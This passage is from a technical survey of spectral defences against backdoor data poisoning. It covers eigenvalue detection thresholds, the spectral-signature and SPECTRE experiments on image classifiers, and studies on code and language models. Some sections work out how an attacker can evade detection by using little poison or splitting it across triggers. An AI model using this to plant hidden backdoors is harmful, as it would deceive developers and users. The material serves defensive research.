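An unreliable test can still be informative. A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when poison is present. Raising an alarm at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, gives a power of 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore provides some information, and has partial power, if its power is above 5%.

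Onatski and colleagues study Gaussian data with a single spike in an unknown direction, as p and n grow with a fixed ratio γ. They prove that when ℓ < σ²√γ, the distributions of the eigenvalues with and without the spike are mutually contiguous, which means that if an event's probability goes to zero under one, it also does under the other. If a test's false-alarm rate goes to zero, its power must therefore go to zero too. So no test based on the eigenvalues is reliable below the threshold, though reliable tests exist above it.

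*Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2018), a later paper on several spikes, shows that the same limit on power applies to every test whose result does not change when the data are rotated. A defender who knows nothing about the direction of the poison has no obvious reason to use any other kind of test on Gaussian data.

Poisoned data are not Gaussian along Δ, but this should not affect the limits for eigenvalue tests, because with isotropic Gaussian noise the eigenvalues depend on the poison only through the size of the spike. In the Gaussian model, the realised size of the spike varies by about √(2/n), or 2% in the running example, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

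### A test on all the eigenvalues

Let x = ℓ²/(γσ⁴), the square of the ratio of the spike to the threshold. If σ² is known and α is the false-alarm rate, Onatski and colleagues prove that the greatest power any eigenvalue test can have against a given spike is

1 − Φ[Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √(−½ ln(1 − x))],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the running example with 5% poison at a separation of 3, the spike is 0.43 and x is 0.73. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the greatest possible power is about 20%. If σ² is unknown, −½[ln(1 − x) + x] replaces −½ ln(1 − x), and the greatest possible power falls to 13%. These values and the others in this section for the running example are calculated from the formulas.

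The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed eigenvalues are with and without a spike. For σ = 1, its logarithm is close to a constant minus

½ Σⱼ ln(z − λⱼ), where z = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).

The outlier formula would put the top eigenvalue at z, which here is 2.26. Below the threshold there is no outlier, but z is still a useful reference point just above the bulk. If the sample eigenvalues lie slightly closer to z than they would with clean data, the sum of logarithms is smaller and the likelihood ratio is larger. The test therefore picks up small shifts in the whole distribution of eigenvalues, whereas a test on the top eigenvalue uses only that one.

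A defender would not know ℓ in advance, so the likelihood-ratio test computes the ratio for a range of spike sizes and takes the largest. Onatski and colleagues simulated the limiting distribution of this test 500,000 times and found that the test's power came close to the maximum. They also derived the power of several existing tests. The table gives the results for a spike of 0.43 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, with the total-variance test added as a simple case of partial power.

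| Test | Limiting power |
|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 5% |
| Classical likelihood-ratio test, corrected for high dimension | 8% |
| John's test (spread of the eigenvalues) | 10% |
| Total variance, σ² known | 15% |
| Greatest possible, σ² unknown | 13% |
| Greatest possible, σ² known | 20% |

Expanding the logarithm in the power formula explains much of the table:

−½ ln(1 − x) = x/2 + x²/4 + x³/6 + …

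The total-variance test achieves exactly the first term. When σ² is unknown, that term disappears, because a larger total variance could mean noisier data. John's test, which measures how unequal the eigenvalues are, achieves the second term. The remaining terms matter most near the threshold, and achieving them requires finer details of the eigenvalue distribution.

As the spike approaches the threshold from below, the greatest possible power tends to 100%. Onatski and colleagues conclude that a test can detect a spike below the threshold with high probability if the spike is close enough, but it must be extremely close. The greatest power is 10% at half the threshold and only 40% at 99% of the threshold. Reaching 50% requires a spike within about 0.2% of the threshold, or 0.001 in the running example. The limiting formula cannot be accurate at such short distances, because with 4,000 points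 the transition itself extends over a range of spikes about 0.07 wide.

Partial power is more useful when a defender can combine evidence across labels. Suppose ten labels each have 4,000 points, 5% of them poisoned, at a separation of 3, and the shifts under different labels have unrelated directions. Multiplying the ten likelihood ratios gives a test with 82% power if σ² is known and 52% if it is not, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

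An attacker who divides the poison between two triggers also leaves some evidence. The earlier split of 200 points at a separation of 3.5 produced spikes of 0.31 and 0.29, both below the threshold of 0.5. By the formula for several spikes, a defender who knows σ² and both spike sizes can achieve a power of at most 24%. The two spikes together are slightly easier to detect than a single spike of 0.43.

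### What the labels add

For Gaussian data with a known mean, the sample covariance contains all the information about the spike. This isn't true of poisoned data, because each point's position along Δ, apart from noise, takes one of only two values. After subtracting the overall mean and scaling to variance 1, these values are

√((1 − ε)/ε) for a poisoned point and −√(ε/(1 − ε)) for a clean one.

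When 5% of the data is poisoned, the poison indicator, scaled to mean zero and variance one, is 4.36 for poisoned points and −0.23 for clean ones. A test that looks for a few points shifted far in the same direction might therefore detect poison that no eigenvalue test can reliably find.

When the two groups are equal in size, the values are 1 and −1, and knowing this does not lower the threshold. Banks and colleagues study equal groups whose centres lie in random directions, with known noise variance and a fixed ratio of points to dimensions. They measure separation by ρ, the squared distance from a group's centre to the overall mean, divided by σ². For two groups this distance is ‖Δ‖/2, so ρ = ‖Δ‖²/(4σ²) = ℓ/σ². They prove that detection is impossible when ρ is below √γ, the BBP threshold.

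In the running example, no test could reliably detect an attacker who poisoned half of the 4,000 points at a separation below 1.41, even with unlimited computing time. This assumes the defender has no clean reference data and no information about the direction of the shift.

Many small groups are different. Banks and colleagues prove that k equal groups are detectable when ρ exceeds

2√(γk log k) + 2 log k,

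while the spectral threshold, the point at which an outlier appears, is (k − 1)√γ. For γ = 0.25, their condition is the weaker of the two from 41 groups upwards, when each group contains at most 2.4% of the data. They conjecture that finding the groups in the region between the two limits is computationally hard. Their theorem covers only groups of equal size, so it does not settle the case of one small poisoned group and one large clean group.

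### Groups of unequal size

The most precise results for two unequal groups concern a related problem in which the data are noisy comparisons between pairs of points. For points i and j, the observation is

Y_ij = √(λ/n) X_i X_j + Z_ij,

where X_i and X_j are the scaled labels above, Z_ij is independent Gaussian noise and λ is the strength of the signal. This is the symmetric model, so called because Y_ij = Y_ji.

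The inner products between centred data points have nearly this form when the number of dimensions p is much larger than the number of points n. With σ = 1, the poison contributes ℓX_iX_j to an inner product, and the noise has a standard deviation of about √p. Dividing by √p gives the symmetric model with λ = ℓ²/γ. Its spectral threshold, λ = 1, again corresponds to ℓ = √γ. In the running example, p and n are comparable, so the noise in different inner products is not close to independent and the results below do not apply directly.

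Barbier, Dia and colleagues (2018), in *Rank-one matrix estimation*, prove a formula for the smallest error with which any method can estimate the signal, under some technical assumptions about the labels. They use it to find the information limit, which is the weakest signal about which any method, however slow, can learn something. This limit equals the spectral threshold when the smaller group's share is above 1/2 − √(1/12), or about 21%, and is lower than the threshold when the share is smaller than that.

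*Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation* (Miolane, 2019) gives an information limit of λ ≈ 0.6 for a 5% group. λ is the square of the ratio of the spike to the spectral threshold, so the spike could be about 23% smaller than that threshold, and the separation about 12% smaller. Below λ ≈ 0.6, the distributions of the data with and without the signal are contiguous, so reliable detection is impossible as well.

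Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane (2016), in *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model*, derive the 21% point from a calculation on random graphs. In their model, the two groups are communities of nodes with the same average number of links, so only the pattern of links distinguishes them. An algorithm estimates each node's group from its neighbours and repeats this over many rounds. If μ measures how much the current estimates reveal about the groups, one more round changes a small μ to approximately

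λμ + (λ/2)[1 − 6ε(1 − ε)]μ².

At λ = 1 the first term leaves μ unchanged, so the estimates improve only if the second term is positive. This happens when ε(1 − ε) < 1/6, meaning that the smaller group makes up less than 21.1% of the data. (The paper prints this inequality backwards, but its conclusion is correct.) The estimates can then keep improving when λ is slightly below 1 if they start out good enough, but not if they start from no information.

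The condition can be stated in terms of the skewness of the labels. Their squared skewness, 1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 4, exceeds 2 exactly when the smaller group makes up less than 21.1% of the data. For a variable with two values, the excess kurtosis is the squared skewness minus 2, so it is zero at 21.1%, and the fourth-moment test of Verzelen and Arias-Castro stops working there.

The expansion is exact, but Caltagirone and colleagues had only numerical checks for some of the other properties they need. They prove that recovery is impossible below a curve that reaches λ ≈ 0.58 for a 5% group. They conjecture that the true limit for sparse graphs lies above this curve and matches the limit others have proved for dense graphs.

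The same kind of expansion suggests what happens when p and n are comparable. Let q be the squared correlation between the estimated and true labels, and let σ = 1. An algorithm can use its estimated labels to estimate the direction of Δ, then project the points onto that direction to improve the labels:

- Labels of quality q give a direction of quality r = (ℓq/γ)/(1 + ℓq/γ).
- Projecting onto that direction gives each point a signal of strength s = ℓr.
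- For small s, the new labels have quality s + (κ²/2 − 1)s², where κ is the skewness of the labels.

At the BBP threshold, where ℓ = √γ, one full round therefore changes q to approximately

q + (κ²/2 − 1 − 1/√γ)q².

The bracket is positive when

ε(1 − ε) < 1/(6 + 2/√γ).

The poisoned group's labels provide an advantage only when the group is a small enough fraction of the data, and that cutoff falls as γ, the number of dimensions per data point, decreases. The cutoff is 21% for very large γ, 17.3% at γ = 4, 14.6% at γ = 1, and 11.3% in the running example, where γ = 0.25. This is a calculation for weak signals, not a theorem. It suggests that the information limit for 5% poison in the running example lies below the BBP threshold, but it doesn't show how far below.

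### Trying every possible poisoned group

For sufficiently rare poison, a direct argument proves that detection is possible below the threshold. Suppose the defender knows the clean mean μ and the number of poisoned points k = εn. The defender goes through every set S of k points and computes

T(S) = ‖Σ_{i∈S} (xᵢ − μ)‖²/k.

With σ = 1, T(S) for a set of clean points is a sum of p squared standard Gaussians, so its average is p. For the set of exactly the poisoned points, the average is p + k‖Δ‖², because their common shift grows faster than the noise when the points are added together.

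The difficulty is that some clean sets will have a large T(S) by chance. There are at most (e/ε)ᵏ sets of size k. By the bound of Laurent and colleagues used earlier for the norm test, a clean set exceeds

p + 2√(pk log(e/ε)) + 2k log(e/ε)

with probability at most (ε/e)ᵏ. On average, then, no more than one clean set exceeds this limit, and raising the limit slightly makes that average go to zero. The poisoned set exceeds it when k‖Δ‖² is larger than the last two terms. Dividing by k and using p/k = γ/ε gives

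‖Δ‖² > 2√(γ log(e/ε)/ε) + 2 log(e/ε).

This has the same form as Banks and colleagues' condition for many equal groups. For k = 1, the search is the norm test.

With 5% poison in the running example, the search requires ‖Δ‖² to exceed 16.9, while the eigenvalue test requires only 10.5. With 1% poison, the search requires 34.9 and the eigenvalue test requires 50.5. The next table compares the critical separations and gives the number of sets the defender would have to examine.

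| Poisoned points among 4,000 | Exhaustive search | Top eigenvalue | Norm | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 10²⁹ |
| 20 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 10⁵⁴ |
| 40 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 10⁹⁶ |
| 80 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 10¹⁶⁹ |
| 200 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 10³⁴³ |

The search has the lower critical separation when fewer than about 80 points, or 2% of the data, are poisoned. Its advantage is large at around ten poisoned points, where both other tests need a separation of 14. As ε shrinks, the ‖Δ‖² needed for detection grows roughly as 1/√ε for the search, apart from a logarithmic factor, and as 1/ε for the eigenvalue test.

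The defender doesn't need to know the clean mean, because it cancels when they compare the average of each set with the average of the remaining points. This comparison raises the required ‖Δ‖² by a factor of only 1/(1 − ε), from 34.9 to 35.2 at 1% poison.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At 5% poison, the search requires a larger separation than the eigenvalue test does, but this does not show that the BBP threshold is the information limit. A better test could exist, and the calculation for unequal groups suggests that one does.

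The data contain enough information to reveal the poison, but no defender could carry out the search at these sizes. For 40 poisoned points, a computer that examined 10¹⁸ sets per second would take about 10⁷⁸ seconds.

### Whether a fast algorithm could do as well

Approximate message passing (AMP) is the best-studied candidate for a faster method. In the symmetric model, AMP starts with a rough estimate of the labels and multiplies it by the matrix of observations. It then adjusts each entry, using the fact that labels can take only two values, and repeats both steps. A correction term in each round removes the effect of the previous estimate on the noise. Each round takes about as long as a matrix multiplication, and a simple recursion predicts the error after any number of rounds.

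AMP uses the structure of the labels, which an ordinary eigenvector calculation ignores. But Barbier and colleagues find that for two unequal groups, whatever their sizes, both methods fail below the same threshold, λ = 1. Above it, AMP gives more accurate labels than the eigenvector.

For a 5% group, this divides the symmetric model into three regions. Below λ ≈ 0.6, no method can learn anything about the groups. Above λ = 1, fast methods can, and AMP achieves the smallest possible error. Between these values, Miolane notes that a slow method could learn something by averaging over all possible labels, weighted by how well they fit the data. Barbier and colleagues prove that AMP falls short of the smallest possible error in such a region, and they conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can outperform it.

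The evidence for this conjecture comes mostly from other problems. Researchers have found similar gaps in error-correcting codes, in physical models of disordered magnets and in the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph. In these problems, known fast algorithms also fail when the data still contain more than enough information for a solution. This makes a fast method for finding weak poison unlikely, but does not rule one out.

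The conjecture also does not apply to a defender with additional information. Barbier and colleagues' second example uses uncentred labels of 0 and 1. The eigenvector method still has a threshold, but AMP recovers some information about the labels at every noise level because their average is not zero. If the smaller group's share is above about 4%, AMP also achieves the smallest possible error at every noise level. In the poisoning problem, uncentred labels correspond to measuring each point from a known clean mean, as the clean-mean test does.

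Knowing the labels of some points can also help. In the random-graph model, Caltagirone and colleagues reveal the true group of a randomly chosen fraction of the nodes. For a small group with λ between their lower curve and 1, they prove that if this fraction is large enough, an algorithm that looks only at each node's neighbourhood can classify the other nodes much better than chance. Above λ = 1, an arbitrarily small fraction is enough. The proof is for graphs, but a defender who had confirmed some poisoned points by hand could similarly use them to estimate the direction of Δ, then check the remaining points along it.

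## Measurements on the features of trained networks

In the running example, clean points vary equally in every direction, but in the representations of trained networks, clean images of birds vary much more along some directions than others. The poison can therefore add more variance than the noise does and still not produce the top eigenvalue.

### The original experiments on images

Tran and colleagues ran their test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier. The grey pixel on planes was one of their attacks. Others used different pairs of classes and different colours, and some marked the images with an X or an L instead of a single pixel. The researchers added 250 or 500 marked images to the 5,000 clean ones under the target label. They call these amounts 5% and 10%, although the marked images make up 4.8% and 9.1% of all images under that label.

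After training, they recorded each image's activations near the end of the network, in the second-to-last of its residual units (small blocks of layers). Many of the later layers worked, but this one caught the most poisoned images on average. For each label, they subtracted the mean representation x̄ and computed the top eigenvector v of the sample covariance. Each image then received the score

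((xᵢ − x̄) · v)²,

which is its squared distance from the mean along v. They discarded the images with the highest scores and retrained the network from scratch on the rest.

The full results cover 18 attacks. With 250 poisoned images, the procedure removed all of them in nine attacks. With 500, it removed all of them in 11 attacks and left at most seven in the others. The weakest result was for planes labelled as birds, where 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, and 7 of 500. Even with 57 left, the retrained network classified only 2% of marked planes as birds, down from 74%. A network trained on clean data classified 1.2% of them as birds.

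Most of the misses occurred when the network had only partly learned the backdoor. Among attacks using 250 poisoned images, at most one poisoned image remained in each of the 12 that succeeded on more than 95% of test images, while between 1 and 57 remained in each of the six that succeeded on less than 90%. This fits the idea that learning the trigger pushes the poisoned representations away from the clean ones.

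Tran and colleagues also tried scoring images by the length of their representation, as in the norm test. The lengths tended to differ between poisoned and clean images, but they overlapped too much to separate the two groups reliably. The test on raw pixels failed even when the researchers turned off the random flips and shifts that normally move the mark around during training.

### What their theorem requires

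Under the earlier condition that ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, the theorem behind the method guarantees a cutoff along the top eigenvector, with less than a fraction ε of the clean points beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points short of it.

Multiplying the condition by ε(1 − ε) gives a spike of at least 6(1 − ε)σ². A second version, for finite samples, requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε, bounded data, and many more points than the running example has. The table compares these conditions with the BBP threshold for the running example with 5% poison. All values are calculated.

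| Condition | Spike | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| BBP threshold | 0.5 | 3.24 |
| Theorem for the population | 5.7 | 10.95 |
| Theorem for finite samples | 9.5 | 14.1 |

The theorem sets a stricter condition than the BBP threshold because it guarantees that the scores can help find the poisoned points. At the BBP threshold, the top eigenvector is still uncorrelated with Δ, so the scores would be useless for this.

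The theorem also covers data with much heavier tails than Gaussian noise. If we know only that the clean points have variance at most σ², the best general bound on the share more than t from the mean is σ²/t². To guarantee that this share is below 5%, the cutoff must be about 4.5σ, compared with 2σ for Gaussian data.

The guarantee is loose. In the running example, it allows up to 190 clean points beyond the cutoff, so if the defender removed the 300 highest-scoring points, the theorem would guarantee only that at least about 110 of them were poisoned. The experimental results were much better, and Tran and colleagues describe the constants as somewhat arbitrary.

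### Checking the spike formula on real features

For two of their attacks, Tran and colleagues published enough statistics to check the spike formula. They give the shift in the mean representation when the poisoned images are added, and the three largest singular values with and without the poison. They do not say how many poisoned images these figures include. Elsewhere they report that 250 were too few for either backdoor to count as successful and that 500 were enough, so the calculation assumes 500.

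The poison fraction ε is then 500/5,500, or 1/11. Adding the poison moves the mean by ε times the separation, so the separation is 11 times the shift. Dividing each squared singular value by the number of images gives an eigenvalue. All values below except the shifts are calculated.

| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 6.19 | 7.34 |
| Separation | 68 | 81 |
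| Spike | 384 | 539 |
| Top eigenvalue with poison | 473 | 645 |
| Second eigenvalue with poison | 265 | 193 |
| Top eigenvalue without poison | 285 | 207 |

The numbers are consistent with the formula. The top eigenvalue must be at least as large as the spike, and in both attacks it is larger by about 100. If the table had been based on 250 poisoned images, the spike for the planes would be 767 and the top eigenvalue 496, which is impossible.

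This check assumes that the singular values are those of the matrix of centred representations, as stated in the main text, although the caption of the published table describes them as those of the covariance matrix. The main text's definition is more plausible because, with 500 poisoned images, the caption's definition would require the poisoned cars to have a variance of about 4,600 in some direction, more than four times the largest variance among clean cats.

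The figures also show that the theorem's condition is far from necessary. If σ² is set to the clean top eigenvalue in each case, the theorem requires separations of about 137 for the planes and 117 for the cars. The actual separations were 68 and 81, yet the procedure removed 493 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images in what appear to be the same two attacks.

### Competing with natural variation

Without any poison, the three largest eigenvalues are 285, 249 and 187 for birds, and 207, 159 and 154 for cats. These reflect ordinary differences between photographs. To dominate the top eigenvector among the birds, the poison's variance has to be larger than 285, however low the noise edge is. In the measurements by Zhang and Wang described earlier, even the second-largest eigenvalue was at least five times the calculated edge, which suggests that poison often has to exceed more than the noise edge.

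The direction of the separation differs from the one in which clean images vary most. For the birds, the top eigenvalue exceeds the spike by only about 90, so the variance of clean images along the line between the means is at most about 99, roughly a third of their largest variance. A defender who looked only along that line would see the poison easily, but the top eigenvector is also affected by the larger natural variation in other directions.

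If only 250 planes were poisoned and the separation stayed at 68, the spike would fall from 384 to 211. The total variance along Δ would then be between 211 and 305, compared with about 272 from the clean images along their own top direction. The top eigenvector could mix these two directions or point mostly along the natural variation. This may be why 57 of the 250 poisoned planes went undetected.

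However, the separation probably changes with the amount of poison. The backdoor for planes succeeded on 74% of test images with 250 poisoned images and on 90% with 500, so the network had learned the trigger better from the larger set. If better learning also increases the separation, halving the poison more than halves the spike. The exchange rates derived earlier keep ‖Δ‖ fixed as ε varies, so they would then underestimate how much stealth an attacker gains by using less poison.

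Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured how the effect of a trigger grows with the amount of poison. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images the attacker's label and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a network had seen, the more strongly it assigned marked images to the attacker's label. In another attack with more poison, the effect had already levelled off. The experiments measured the network's output, not ‖Δ‖, but they suggest that the separation depends on ε mainly when poison is scarce.

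In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples could fail to learn a backdoor, but learned it reliably from the same examples mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean examples, which lets the model identify the trigger as the feature that distinguishes the poisoned ones. Adding clean data lowers ε, which would eventually shrink the spike if the separation stayed fixed. But the separation may grow if the clean data also helps the model recognise the trigger. Clarke and colleagues measured behaviour, so the net effect on the covariance is unknown.

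### Small poison fractions

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the method of Tran and colleagues with fewer poisoned images. The main experiments used trucks labelled as deer, again on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. Each representation had 4,096 activations and each label had 5,000 clean images, so the aspect ratio was about 0.8.

They proposed an alternative, SPECTRE, which estimates the covariance of the clean images using a method that a minority of poisoned points can't distort much. It then rescales the data so that clean images vary about equally in every direction, which removes the advantage of the natural variation. The table gives the results for a one-pixel trigger. Both methods removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones. "Success" is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's label.

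| Poisoned images | Success without defence | Removed by top-eigenvector score | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0% |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 2% | 30 | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, filtering by the top-eigenvector score removed only clean images, and the backdoor worked better after retraining than before. Hayase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the loss of clean data. But removing about 188 clean images raises the poison fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5% (calculated), so some of the improvement may be ordinary variation between training runs.

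Other attacks showed an even sharper drop. In one clean-label attack, the top-eigenvector score removed all of the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125. The network had learned the backdoor well in both cases: without any defence, the backdoor succeeded on 93% of test images with 250 poisoned images and on 84% with 125. One would expect such a sudden failure if the poison's variance had fallen below that of a natural direction, because the top eigenvector then switches to the natural direction. Hayase and colleagues give the same explanation for the method's failures in general. They report that in real data the poison commonly separates from clean images along directions of low variance.

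The representations therefore still contained enough signal at these low rates for SPECTRE to find the poison. In an ablation (a test with parts of the method left out), SPECTRE removed 124 of 125 poisoned images when it rescaled the data with a robust estimate of the clean covariance, but only 51 when it used the ordinary sample covariance. The sample covariance includes the poison, so rescaling with it also cancels the variance that the poison added.

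Hayase and colleagues also split the poison between several triggers, which divides the spike, as calculated earlier. With 500 poisoned images, filtering by the top-eigenvector score removed 471 when all had the same pixel mark, 172 with two different marks and 147 with three. With 250 poisoned images and three marks, it removed none.

Splitting the poison among several marks should make each trigger harder to learn, but the attacker can compensate by putting all the marks on the same test image. With 250 poisoned images divided among three marks, a single mark succeeded 50% of the time, and all three together succeeded 91% of the time.

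Hayase and colleagues repeated the experiments with nine other pairs of classes. When all 125 poisoned images carried the same mark, SPECTRE removed at least 118 in every case. When they divided the images among three marks, it removed fewer than half in five of the nine cases. In one of these it removed only one poisoned image, and the backdoor still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. The researchers suspect that in such cases the network merges the representations of poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined. They also gave SPECTRE the number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess.

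An independent comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues gave quite different results. They used CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet and measured the retrained network's accuracy on marked images. In one dirty-label attack at a 5% poison rate, the top-eigenvector method raised this accuracy only from 12.9% to 13.6%. In a clean-label attack at the same rate, it raised the accuracy from 41.9% to 85.6%, close to the network's 87.1% on unmarked images. SPECTRE reached only 51.2% in that attack. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on the attack, the network and the implementation, so neither paper's results will necessarily hold in a new setting.

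### Code and language models

Developers now also apply the test to models that process computer code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, examined it in 252 combinations of attack and settings. They used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models pretrained on code, to summarise Python functions in English. Every poisoned function had the same false summary, saying that the function loads safely from disk.

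The attacks used three kinds of trigger. One inserted the same piece of dead code (code that has no effect) every time, another inserted randomly generated dead code, and the third renamed variables differently depending on the function. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded on 100% of test cases, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

The number of eigenvectors mattered a great deal at low poison rates. Work on code models usually scores each example along the top 10 eigenvectors. At 1% poison, attacks still succeeded 98% of the time on average when the defender used one to three eigenvectors, but 11% of the time with 10 or more. This suggests that the poison added an unusual amount of variance in some direction, but that several natural directions had more. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer eigenvectors work better at higher poison rates, but their evidence is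 weak because the difference at 5% and 10% poison is smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

The defence could do worse with more poison, even though the spike was larger. With commonly used settings, the attack that always inserted the same code succeeded 0% of the time at 1% poison but 98% of the time at 5%. The best settings that Le and colleagues found reduced that 98% to 28%. At 10% poison, randomly generated dead code still succeeded 99% of the time under the best settings. More poison is easier to notice but harder to remove completely, and a small remainder can be enough for the backdoor to work. Accordingly, the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the outcome much better than the share of the poison that the defender had removed, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31.

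The researchers found these best settings by comparing results after retraining, using attacks whose details they knew. A defender without those details would not know which settings to choose.

Le and colleagues also ran a small test on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% poison. Using 50 eigenvectors instead of 10, along with other adjustments, reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for the renamed variables and from 100% to 50% for the random dead code. The fixed dead code still succeeded every time. These success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test cases.

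*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for general language models. The team fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama-2-7B on question-answering data of which 10% was poisoned. One defence they tested, CUBE, looks for clusters in the model's internal activations, or hidden states. On one dataset it found every poisoned example under all four attacks, but only about a third of the examples it flagged were poisoned (calculated from the published scores). The poisoned examples evidently differed from most clean ones in their hidden states, but so did many clean examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test the top-eigenvector score. Their own method examines how each example would change the model's weights, so it does not need the poisoned examples to form a group.

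*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the 2018 score as one step of its defence, on the same reasoning that a shared trigger creates a dominant direction in the covariance. The evidence discussed here comes mostly from small image classifiers, and the language models in it are small or several years old. The results are good evidence that backdoors can leave a visible direction of variance, but they give little basis for predicting how much variance that direction would carry in the largest current models.

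The test cannot be run without the poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data, for instance because the model is open-source or the attacker has deleted the poisoned examples. This auditor has no poisoned representations from which to compute a covariance and has to search for the trigger instead.

### Why an outlier does not prove poisoning

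Clean data can produce the same kind of outlier. If the images with one label form two equally large subgroups whose means are a distance D apart, the spike formula with ε = 1/2 gives a spike of size D²/4. Poisoning 5% of the data gives one of size 0.0475‖Δ‖², so the subgroups produce the larger spike whenever D exceeds 0.44‖Δ‖.

In the running example, two clean subgroups only 1.6 apart would add a spike of 0.64, more than the 0.58 from 200 poisoned points at a separation of 3.5. A defender might not recognise the subgroups, because they would overlap so much that a histogram of the data along the line between them would have a single peak.

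Tran and colleagues tested whether natural subgroups would hide the poison. They merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into one class called "pets" and added marked cars with that label. In all four versions of this attack, at both poison rates, their procedure removed every poisoned image. When they instead labelled marked pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained.

The difference between cats and dogs evidently did not dominate the top eigenvector in this experiment. The network was trained to give both the same label, so it may have learned few features that separate them. The result does not rule out false alarms, because Tran and colleagues did not report whether the merged class had an unusually large top eigenvalue without poison.

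Their figures for birds and cats suggest that a defender could look for a label with an unusually large gap between its first two eigenvalues. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second rose from 1.15 without poison to 1.8 with it for birds, and from 1.30 to 3.3 for cats (all calculated). But this compares only two labels, and a label with two distinct natural subgroups could also have a large gap.

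Hayase and colleagues also had to find which label the attacker had targeted. They chose the label with the strongest signal after rescaling, and this was correct for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. However, the procedure would select a label even on a clean dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental. They created a backdoor in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting hats onto pictures of cats. The labels were still correct, and a photograph of a cat wearing a hat is plausible. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to classify the picture as a cat.

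An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to other ImageNet pictures could make a network classify them as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for deer in CIFAR-10. They conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

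The top-eigenvector test assumes that the poison causes the largest variance. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature, meaning that each additional training example with the trigger changes the network's output more than an additional example with any other equally common feature would. A natural subgroup can have a large variance without having this effect. Their defence raised accuracy on marked images to between 83% and 85% in all eight of their attacks, but it required training 100,000 networks for each attack.

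They also point out that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to prefer finding the trigger. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to make the network safe, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether an attacker has tampered with the data.

The defender has to look at the highest-scoring images to answer that question. This may be enough in a dirty-label attack, since a person would notice trucks labeled as deer. In a clean-label attack, every image matches its label, and the only visible evidence may be a small mark that many of the images share.

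## Whether a poison can work and stay below the threshold

In several of the CIFAR-10 experiments, a backdoor worked on most test images even though the top eigenvector did not reveal it. Nobody can yet calculate how strong a poison must be to work on networks like the ones in those experiments. For linear regression, a short calculation gives the poison's effect in terms of the same spike ℓ that appears in the covariance.

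### The effect of a poison on a linear model

Suppose that in the two-group model each clean point is labeled +1 or −1 at random, so the clean features carry no information about the label, and every poisoned point is labeled +1. A developer fits a score f(x) = b + βᵀx to the labels by least squares and predicts +1 whenever the score is positive. How much does the score rise when someone adds Δ to an input?

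With unlimited data, β = Σ⁻¹c, where c lists the covariance of each feature with the label y. Let t be 1 for a poisoned point and 0 for a clean one. The features are related to the label only through the shift tΔ, so c is Δ multiplied by the covariance of t and y. Both E[ty] and E[y] equal ε, so that covariance is ε − ε², or ε(1 − ε). Since Δ is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue σ² + ℓ,

β = ε(1 − ε)Δ/(σ² + ℓ), and adding Δ to an input raises its score by βᵀΔ = ℓ/(σ² + ℓ).

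The poison fraction and the separation therefore affect the score only through ℓ. At the BBP threshold, where ℓ = σ²√γ, the rise is √γ/(1 + √γ). The rise is one third in the running example and 0.05 with 400,000 points, so a poison must have a smaller effect to stay below the threshold in a larger dataset.

The effect itself has no threshold. It grows smoothly from zero, so a poison below the BBP threshold still changes the score.

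The calculation assumes fixed features, an unregularised fit that uses the population covariance, and uninformative clean features. The last assumption makes the model easy to influence, because nothing else competes with the trigger.

Suppose instead that one extra coordinate u equals the true class, +1 or −1, and that all the poisoned points come from the −1 class. Then y = u + 2t, and the trigger has to overcome a score near −1. The average score of a triggered input from that class works out as

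−1 + 4ε + 2(1 − 2ε)ℓ′/(σ² + ℓ′), where ℓ′ = ε(1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖²,

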